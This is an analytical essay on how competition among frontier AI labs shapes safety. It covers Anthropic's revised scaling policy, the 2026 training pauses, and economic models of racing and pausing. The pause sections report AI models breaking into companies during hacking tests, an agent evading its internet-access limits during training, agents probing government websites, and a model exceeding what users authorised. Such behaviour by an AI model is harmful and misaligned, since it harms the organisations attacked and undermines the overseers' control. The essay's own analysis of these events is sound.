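In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, whatever rivals did. The policy always had an exception in case competitors were reckless, though it was very narrow at first. However, Holden Karnofsky, who led a later rewrite of the policy, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

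Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies such a promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab stops while the others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It admits this has not happened yet.

In an appendix, Anthropic makes a promise about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could make AI advance twice as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. If Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release for as long as that takes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

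This resembles the rule that the leader follows in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a lab takes as many precautions as its lead allows. OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. It starts from strict safeguards and lets the lab relax them when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic starts from a lower standard and raises it when rivals are careful or far behind:

| Situation | OpenAI's framework (2025) | Anthropic's policy for highly capable models (2026) |
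|---|---|---|
| No rival has, or will soon have, a comparable model | Usual safeguards apply | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| A rival's comparable model has weaker safeguards | May loosen its own, on four conditions | Keeps its existing protections but has no duty to delay |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Usual safeguards apply | Must match or exceed theirs, and delay until it does |

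Anthropic is free of the duty in the first row if it thinks its rivals are close, and it makes that judgment itself. It has a commercial reason to overestimate how close they are, and it can't see their unreleased models. The promise also ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Google dropped some of its standards in 2023 when it no longer thought it was ahead, and Anthropic's policy would allow it to do the same.

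Anthropic added one check on its own judgment. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve. It must also acknowledge when it thinks the total risk is high. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the July 2026 version, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where no clause requires it, but this wording does not commit it to anything.

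Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were at first unhappy about the change but later saw it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep its old promise, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would break. They still worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

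### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers had anything similar. On Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead of any public model.

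This seems to fit the reinvestment claim better than anything else a lab did that year. Anthropic gave up sales because of a danger it had found in testing, before any public disaster. The decision would have been harder if a rival had been about to release an equally capable model, because attackers could soon have gotten the same help elsewhere. The new policy did not require the restriction. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy only weeks earlier.

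But the decision restricted who could use the model and did not slow the development of the next one. A lab can still use a restricted model for its own research, so it may be improving its models as fast as ever. If the model is expensive to run and chips are scarce, the lost sales may also be smaller than they seem.

### The summer pauses

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,000 test runs had found three break-ins by Claude, and in August Meta reported one by its Muse model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

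Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework, and was pausing some work on the model. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had put its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused the part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pauses to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

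OpenAI's new monitoring may use up more of the lab's margin than the pause, because the monitoring is permanent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put its overhead at about 20% in computing power. If all of OpenAI's work needed 20% more computing power, the same chips would do only 83% as much, which over a year is like losing two months. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI probably doesn't monitor all of its work so heavily and computing power isn't the only thing that limits progress.

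Anthropic responded similarly. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause did not stop new products. Over the autumn it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, many of them from teams that train models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, which would bring the total to roughly 150.

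### The autumn pauses

OpenAI's new precautions soon failed. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got around the limits on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, within days, paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In either case, OpenAI was responding to something its models had already done.

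Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites both decisions as examples of how the company now paces its work. It also describes new requirements, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and no live internet access during frontier training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month, so the September pause must have ended by then, at least in part.

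On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

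| Act (2026) | Lab's position | Trigger | Length | Cost | What resumed or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | Probably ahead | Hacking ability found in tests | Open-ended | Public sales | Development had not stopped |
| OpenAI slows Astra and pauses some training, August | Near the front, with Astra about to lead | Hugging Face incident and tests of Astra | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Training time, then about 20% extra computing for monitoring | Large run, then Astra's release |
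| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training, August | Near the front | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | Some training and testing, then staff | Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Narrowly ahead | Agent evaded internet limits | Under two and a half months | A competitive cost it has not quantified | Enough work to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
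| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Narrowly ahead | Failed internal tests | Planned October release dropped | A flagship release | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Tied for first | None, by its own account | At least six weeks | Time, and over 100 more staff moved | Pretraining due in January |

### Margin, incidents and failed tests

The August pauses, OpenAI's September pause and Microsoft's security drives all followed incidents. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face break-in quiet, because the victim had noticed it. Anthropic found its own break-ins by checking old test records, which suggests more vigilance, though it reported them only after OpenAI's disclosure. Google needed more prompting. It reported in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

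The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of working checks. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about the model before release, and the company gave up the launch because of test results. It did so even though it was only a few points ahead of Anthropic, a much smaller lead than it had in 2023. GPT-4o's testers, by contrast, had nine days and a fixed launch date. But fear of another scandal may also have influenced the Astra decision, which came days after an agent had escaped its limits.

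Spare margin explains little of OpenAI's decision to pause. The company led by only about three index points in September, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The shortage may even have made pausing easier, because chips that aren't training a model can serve customers instead.

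Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain as a response to an incident. OpenAI's best public model was just as capable, so Anthropic didn't have a secure lead, and the policy's promise about a significant lead can't have required the delay. Anthropic therefore did more than its own rules required. At 15 index points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points. If the delay carried through to release and OpenAI continued at full speed, Anthropic would go from a tie to a clear second place.

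Anthropic may not lose much by delaying its next model. It can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, and some of the work done during the delay may help it commercially. Protecting the weights also keeps its most valuable secret from competitors, much as Microsoft's security spending helped it grow. Money was not an obstacle, because Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which is fair if rivals do not slow down too.

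Meta's case makes the link between leads and restraint look even weaker. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it had no lead to rely on. Its August break-in, during a test by an outside company, may have made it more cautious. A company that is behind and has fewer customers waiting for its next model may also lose little by delaying.

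### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, who had already discussed a voluntary pause with his staff, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators.

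That pledge differs from the clauses about competitors because having evaluators in the building takes little time from training, so a lab can keep the pledge whether it is ahead or behind. The evaluators could also see whether a lab had really stopped during a pause and what it did with the time.

Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and offered Meta's own delay as an example of what a company could do alone. His argument has some merit, since none of the pauses so far needed an agreement. But acting alone works only if each lab's judgment is good enough and its rivals don't take advantage of its delay.

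In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit the use of AI to build better AI and control the pace of development. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

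Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

### The suspicion of protecting incumbents

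Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules because rules would protect them from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. As a hypothetical example, if complying with a new law cost every lab $100 million a year, a lab earning $50 billion a year would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup earning $1 billion would spend 10%. A limit on the pace of progress could also keep the labs that asked for it in the lead.

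Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that, under American competition law, courts could treat an agreement between labs to pause as a restriction of output, which is what cartels do to keep prices high. An existing law that protects joint research does not cover such agreements. Felstead thinks Congress should allow narrow, temporary exceptions for safety. Until it does, labs have a legal reason to announce their pauses separately and hope that rivals follow, which is more or less what they have done.

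The suspicion fits the proposed laws better than the pauses. A lab that stops its own training or drops a release does nothing to hold back a startup. The large companies also disagree with each other. Meta, one of the richest, saw no need for a general slowdown. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Both companies would probably write this whatever their motives, so the details of any law, such as who is exempt and who runs the tests, will be better evidence than the essays.

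### Pausing while rivals pause

If Anthropic and OpenAI each pause for two weeks, the gap between them stays the same, although both may lose ground to anyone who continues. The overlapping pauses of August therefore hurt each lab's competitive position less than pausing alone would have, and we can't tell from them whether a leader would give up part of its lead.

The labs may have stopped together because they saw each other slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts this when a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slower. A simpler explanation is that they had the same problem at the same time. In tests at several labs, models with strong hacking abilities had access to the internet, and the break-ins became public within weeks of each other. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused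 in September without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. If so, it wasn't relying on them to stop too, which makes the September pause somewhat better evidence of restraint than the August ones.

The labs still lack a way to check on each other. OpenAI has proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published its own results. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it had to decide whether its lead was significant.

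Pauses this short show that frontier labs can stop parts of their work without collapsing, even with rivals close behind, but not how a lab would behave if stopping meant losing first place for good. Anthropic could face that choice in January if its next model still falls short of the new standard and OpenAI has moved ahead. Anthropic's written rules would let it start training anyway.

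## Whether a leader that slows down reduces the risk

When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, it acted on the belief that slower development is safer. If that belief is right, a secure leader might reduce the risk unintentionally, by losing its urgency. But it is uncertain whether a lead makes the leader slower, and whether a slower leader makes the world safer.

### The incentive to wait and the incentive to pre-empt

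The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an invention is worth less to a monopolist than to a newcomer with no existing product to replace. This replacement effect helps explain Google's delay with chatbots.

Suppose a leading lab earns $50 billion a year, and a better model would raise that by $10 billion. If a small rival that earns nothing today released such a model first, the rival would earn $25 billion a year and the leader's earnings would drop to $20 billion. The rival has more to gain from the new model than the leader does, so it should try harder.

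This assumes that nobody else will build the model if the leader doesn't. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that the incentive can reverse when a rival is close to the same invention. The leader then earns $60 billion if it builds the model first and $20 billion if the rival does, so the model is worth $40 billion to the leader, and it should outspend the rival. If the leader thinks the rival will otherwise succeed with probability $q$, the model is worth $10 + 30q$ billion dollars to the leader, which exceeds the rival's $25 billion when $q$ is above a half.

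A secure lead keeps $q$ low for a while. The leader can relax while its rivals are far behind, but it should speed up again as they get closer. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in the month after it released GPT-4 in 2023, which is consistent with this pattern, though a chip shortage could also explain it.

The replacement effect is probably weaker in frontier AI than in a mature industry, because a new model can bring in new customers as well as replace an old product. If the better model raised the leader's earnings to $100 billion instead of $60 billion, it would be worth $50 billion even without a rival. A lab can also use a model it never sells to speed up its own research. The effect may therefore delay releases more than it reduces work on capabilities. Google, for example, kept training larger language models while it withheld its chatbots.

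### Competition and the pace of innovation

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and three co-authors studied the overall effect of competition on innovation in a 2005 article, *Competition and Innovation*. They compared the patents of British listed companies from 1973 to 1994 with the profit margins in their industries, treating thin margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U.

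In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the firms are. When two firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each tries harder to get ahead. When one firm is behind, fierce competition makes catching up less rewarding, so the laggard tries less hard. The incentive to get ahead dominates where competition is weak, because firms there spend more of their time level with each other, while the discouragement of laggards dominates where competition is strong.

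Anthropic and OpenAI are level now, and on this account the wish to escape a tie should be pushing both hard. If one gained a secure lead, it would lose that motive. But the article is poor evidence for how much a leader would slow down. In its model, the laggard can copy the leader's previous step for free, so a leader that is one step ahead does no research at all. Patents also measure innovation of every kind. A later study of American firms by Aamir Hashmi found that innovation declined mildly with competition instead of following an inverted U.

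A secure leader would probably push less hard than a lab tied for first, at least until a rival came close. It would be unwise to count on a large slowdown while the market is growing.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models when a leader would slow down for the sake of its own profits, and how this would affect the danger. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one. The safety threshold, which reflects alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g$, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard depends on how far that firm is above the threshold.

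In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Eventually both firms are at the threshold and advance together only as fast as safety improves, with no further risk. By then the leader has given up its entire lead, whereas the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model takes precautions and still wins.

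The condition for this equilibrium is easiest to see if the hazard has the same value $\lambda$ everywhere above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. If both firms race instead of keeping to safety's pace, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, but they face the hazard $\lambda$. Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least as large as the extra growth:

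$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because it loses growth and the rival doesn't slow down in return. The leader will still slow down if $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and safety moving at half the firms' top speed, these two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown if the hazard is below 0.5, and racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium if it is above 1. In between, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it raced too, which is enough to make it race.

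When safety progresses faster, firms give up less by holding back. If safety moved at nine tenths of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because keeping to its pace would reduce the firms' growth very little.

However, the pacing equilibrium doesn't make every leader stop. If safety is too far behind, a leader earns more by racing on, because stopping would mean a long wait during which it is still exposed to danger. So if frontier models are already far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe, the profit motive alone would not stop a leader, even one with a long lead.

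### Progress that rivals cannot see

Hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose a lab's progress stays secret for six months, until it releases a model, and working safely halves a lab's speed. If the lab secretly races for those six months while its rival works safely, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't undo that lead.

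In the middle range of hazards, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the delay before discovery is short enough. The longest delay that still allows pacing increases with the hazard. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a discount rate of 3 on future profits, raising the hazard from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles that delay. If the hazard is too low, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the delay is.

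A lab could shorten the delay by letting outsiders watch its internal work, as Amodei's essay proposes. In the model, labs have a selfish reason to do so, because each can gain from a slowdown that secrecy would prevent. But a lab that has already slowed down can't get this benefit unless its rivals open up too.

### What a year of safety research is worth

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the rate depends on the labs' own research. Gan's model covers a future "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In this model, labs use half of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers.

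Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$, which reduces both:

$$\text{hazard} = (\text{state hazard} + \text{step hazard}) \times e^{-S}.$$

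A lab that slows down learns more before each step, but it is also exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Slowing down lowers the risk only if the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the danger of the extra exposure.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to the stock, so a year adds about 1.03. Since $e^{-1.03}$ is about 0.36, a year of research cuts the hazard of every later model by nearly two thirds. For example, a model's monthly hazard would be 3.6% instead of 10%.

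If the hazard over the whole period adds up to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance. If the lab instead pauses for a year at the start, continues its usual safety research, and then develops at the original pace, the hazard during development falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The year of waiting adds only about 0.02, because the first model isn't very dangerous yet. The total is then 0.51, which gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

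This result is not independent evidence that a pause would work. The 75% and the 40% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40%. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the 0.36 only restates those judgments.

The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario to estimate how a month's delay at different dates changes the total hazard. At the start, with the usual safety research, a month's delay reduces the total hazard by 0.117. The benefit then falls, and from about month 16 of the 18, a delay increases the hazard, because the lab already has a very dangerous model in use and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. On these assumptions,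 a leader that plans to use its lead for a pause should not wait until the end of development to do so.

### One careful lab among three

A lab can slow itself down but can't slow its competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three equal labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan compares a race, a common rule that limits research at every lab, and a case where one lab limits itself:

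| What the labs do | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab almost stops | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% each | 6% |

The single lab achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule does, mostly because its own models account for only a third of the danger. If its rivals had kept exactly the same speed, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. The rivals slow down a little in this example, but if the prize were smaller relative to what they already had to lose, a small slowdown by one lab would make them speed up.

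In this scenario, a slower pace reduces the risk far more than extra safety work does. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, more than the 20% that OpenAI pledged, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If labs instead coordinated on a slower pace and kept the usual 5% safety share, it would fall to 5.8%. Doing both would lower it to 4.1%.

The safety share has so little effect partly because the labs in the model respond to safer technology by racing harder. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Real labs need revenue and wouldn't do this, so the model probably exaggerates how much racing would offset the safety gain.

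These figures depend on the scenario's inputs, and Gan does not present them as a forecast. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median risk estimates are 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model no longer accounts for why labs would put half of their computing power into capability research.

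The three labs also start from equal positions, so this comparison doesn't show what a secure leader could achieve. If most of the danger came from one lab's models, its restraint would matter more.

### A less careful rival takes over

A leader that slows down may be overtaken by somebody worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this danger for two countries, where the follower is six months behind and builds safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.

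On Gan's assumptions, a leader that stops with a six-month lead has 12 months before the follower catches up. The follower slows down because 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Two American labs probably fall between these cases, since they have similar computing power but also learn from each other. Their leads have usually been much shorter than six months, so the leader would have less time to spare.

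The time a follower needs to catch up also shrinks during a pause, even if both countries stop and the gap in capability stays the same, because their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that broke the agreement after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that broke it after two years would need 5.7. A lead on a capability index could therefore look unchanged while it became less secure.

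The choice of how to slow down makes an enormous difference to the risk for the whole world:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing power to safety | 29% |
| Spends 5% on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
| Does just enough capability research to stay ahead (0.85%) | 72% |
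| Slows down only enough to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling | 97% |

The 12-month pause reduces the risk almost as much as a pause by both countries, which would lower it to 27%. This is the strongest support in Gan's work for the idea that a leader with a real lead can make the world safer on its own. By contrast, one careful lab among three equals has only a small effect.

The ceiling makes the leader's own development safer, but it slows the leader most near the end of the period, when the models are most dangerous. A less careful follower can then catch up and add its own risk. A lab that delays only after its tests reveal a serious threat could have the same problem.

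These results assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other country's. Without that assumption, the follower's development remains dangerous after the leader has finished, and the risk with a 24-month pause by both countries rises from 7% to 79%. Whether a leader's restraint helps may therefore depend less on how long it pauses than on what it could do about a careless rival afterwards.

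The objection also depends on the rival being less careful. If the rival takes safety as seriously as the leader does, losing the lead is bad for the leader's shareholders but not obviously bad for anyone else.

### The jump after a pause

Another objection is that a lab can quickly make up the progress it lost during a pause, because it keeps buying chips while it waits and can use them all at once when it resumes.

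Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for a year has four times as much at the end. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If the lab again uses half of its computing power for research, it will at first move twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. It could instead follow its original path a year late, using one eighth of its computing power, and use some of the rest for more safety research.

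A year's pause with the freed research power devoted to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 15% if the lab then returns to the original pace, or to 20% if it resumes with half of its computing power. The two pauses start six weeks apart, so the way the lab resumes may not account for the whole difference.

Gan's model may understate the danger of the jump. It measures the hazard of a step by how far capability advances, so ten steps in a month are as dangerous as ten steps in a year, except for the safety knowledge gained over the longer period. But testers need time to examine each new AI model before the lab builds the next, and governments need time to respond. A jump could leave too little time for either.

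After giving up a year of its lead, a lab would also have to resume at a deliberately slow pace. With idle research capacity and rivals close behind, it would be very tempted to use its spare chips to make up the lost time.

### Deliberate slowing and inertia

The benefit of a pause also depends on what the lab learns during it. Gan's formula gives the following risks for a year-long pause at the start of the takeoff period, if the lab then develops at the original pace:

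| What the lab does during the year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Moves its research computing power to safety | 15% |
| Keeps up its usual safety research | 40% |
| Does no dedicated safety research but learns from the models in use | 57% |
| Learns nothing | 76% |

The risk with no pause is 75%, so a lab that pauses for the year and learns nothing makes things slightly worse. Pausing without learning is far more dangerous later. Just before the end of the period, a single month of it would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

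The 57% figure depends on Gan's assumption that half of a lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from watching how customers use its models. This may overstate how much a complacent lab learns, because somebody still has to look at the evidence and recognise a problem.

A lab that slows down deliberately can stop early, while its models are still fairly safe, and use its researchers and chips for safety work. A lab that is slow through inertia doesn't choose when it slows down, so it may hurry through the early stages and then get stuck in internal disputes once it has a dangerous model in use. Its safety research may be slow too.

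But inertia could still help if universities, governments and other labs produce most of the useful safety research and share it, because a sluggish leader would give them more time, just as a careful one would. Fudenberg and Koh assume something like this, since the safety threshold in their model rises whatever the firms do. In Gan's model the lab has to produce the knowledge itself, so the extra time would help much less.

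A leader that slows down probably reduces the risk somewhat. Outside researchers can use the extra time to study many problems without the leader's help, but some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, which the leader may not let them see. The extra time also lasts only until a rival overtakes the leader, and a sluggish leader may be slow to notice when that happens, as Google was in 2022.

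## Signs that separate safety reinvestment from complacency

An outsider can't tell from a late release alone whether a lab delayed the model to study it or was merely slow. Most of what labs publish is similarly ambiguous. A lab will probably have a safety team, a published framework and a chief executive who talks about risk whether it is reinvesting in safety, growing complacent or expanding. A useful sign is one that labs in some of these situations are much more likely to show than labs in others.

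Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of reinvesting labs, 90% of complacent labs and 95% of expanding labs publish a safety framework. Someone who thinks the three explanations equally likely, and then learns that a lab has a framework, should put reinvestment at 34%, complacency at 32% and expansion at 34%, which is hardly a change. Now suppose instead that the lab cancels a finished flagship model because it failed a safety test, and that 30% of reinvesting labs, 3% of complacent labs and 5% of expanding labs would do this. From the same starting point, reinvestment rises to 79%, while complacency falls to 8% and expansion to 13%.

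Nobody knows the real percentages, and the signs can't simply be added together, because several can have the same cause. Fear after one scandal can lead a lab to cancel a release, hire safety researchers and publish more incident reports in the same month. Those three signs are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The explanations also fit individual decisions better than whole companies. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer, but within about a year of releasing it, the company was refusing chips to its safety researchers.

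### What each explanation predicts

| Sign | Safety reinvestment | Complacency | Expansion | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share and absolute spending | Both rise as the lead grows | Both drift, and nobody asks whether they are enough | Spending rises but the share falls | The lab, or an auditor | The lab decides what counts as safety |
| Promised and delivered compute | Chips arrive on schedule | Nobody keeps track | Products and capability research get chips first | The safety team and whoever allocates chips | A vague promise is easy to keep |
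| Days of testing before release | More for more dangerous models | Fewer after each release without harm | As many as the launch date allows | Testers inside and outside the lab | Better tools can do more in fewer days |
| Releases stopped at a cost | Some, after failed tests | Almost none, because tests rarely look for new faults | Few, mostly for commercial reasons | Staff, and customers if the lab had announced a date | The model may have been poor, or a government may have stepped in |
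| Timing of safety spending | Rises when tests or forecasts show danger | Rises only after an incident | Rises when an incident threatens sales | The lab, and partly anyone who follows its hiring | The lab may have had an incident that outsiders don't know about |
| Incident reports | Prompt and full, even if nobody else noticed | Late, because the lab notices late | Late or partial when a launch is near | Victims and regulators | Better detection produces more reports |
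| Near misses and dissent | The lab investigates and sometimes changes its plans | Managers explain them away | Managers accept the point and go ahead | Staff, the board and outside evaluators | Small problems with happy endings make good publicity |
| Retention of safety staff | They stay and have authority | They leave or stop objecting | They leave for lack of resources | Current and former staff | Pay and rival offers also move people |
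| Safety work when the lead shrinks | Falls, unless the lab fixed a minimum in advance | Vigilance recovers once the lab notices | Changes little, or falls if money is short | Anyone who compares successive models | A new danger may arrive at the same time as a new rival |

The last row may look backwards because safety work that depends on a lead should shrink when the lead does, as Google's standards did in 2023. A lab that keeps its precautions as its lead shrinks either committed to them in advance or never needed the lead to maintain them. A complacent lab might become more careful after losing first place, because a rival's success ends its complacency. Extra safety work at that point doesn't necessarily reflect well on the lab, which may have been doing too little before.

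A stopped release is probably the most informative sign on the list, because the lab loses sales whatever its motives, but it is evidence of safety reinvestment only if the lab made the choice itself. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. In June the government had also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. These should not be counted as voluntary delays, because the caution was the government's.

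Days of testing are hard to compare across labs, because ten people can do more in nine days than three people can, so the trend within one lab is more informative. If testing fell from 40 days to 30 and then to 20 while the models became more capable, and nothing had gone wrong in between, it would resemble the drift at NASA before the Challenger launch. Another useful sign would be whether the lab had ever moved a release date because of what the testers found.

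The timing of a precaution can be better evidence of reinvestment than its size. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections than it had used before, although it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues cite this to show how hard it is to measure a model's abilities, but it is also a case of a lab taking a precaution without waiting for an incident. OpenAI's newer mental health tests are harder to interpret. They simulate long conversations that change with the model's replies, so they can find faults that a fixed script would miss. The tests are useful, but OpenAI added them in 2026, after families had sued it over suicides, and at that point any lab might have done so, whether it was reinvesting, complacent or expanding.

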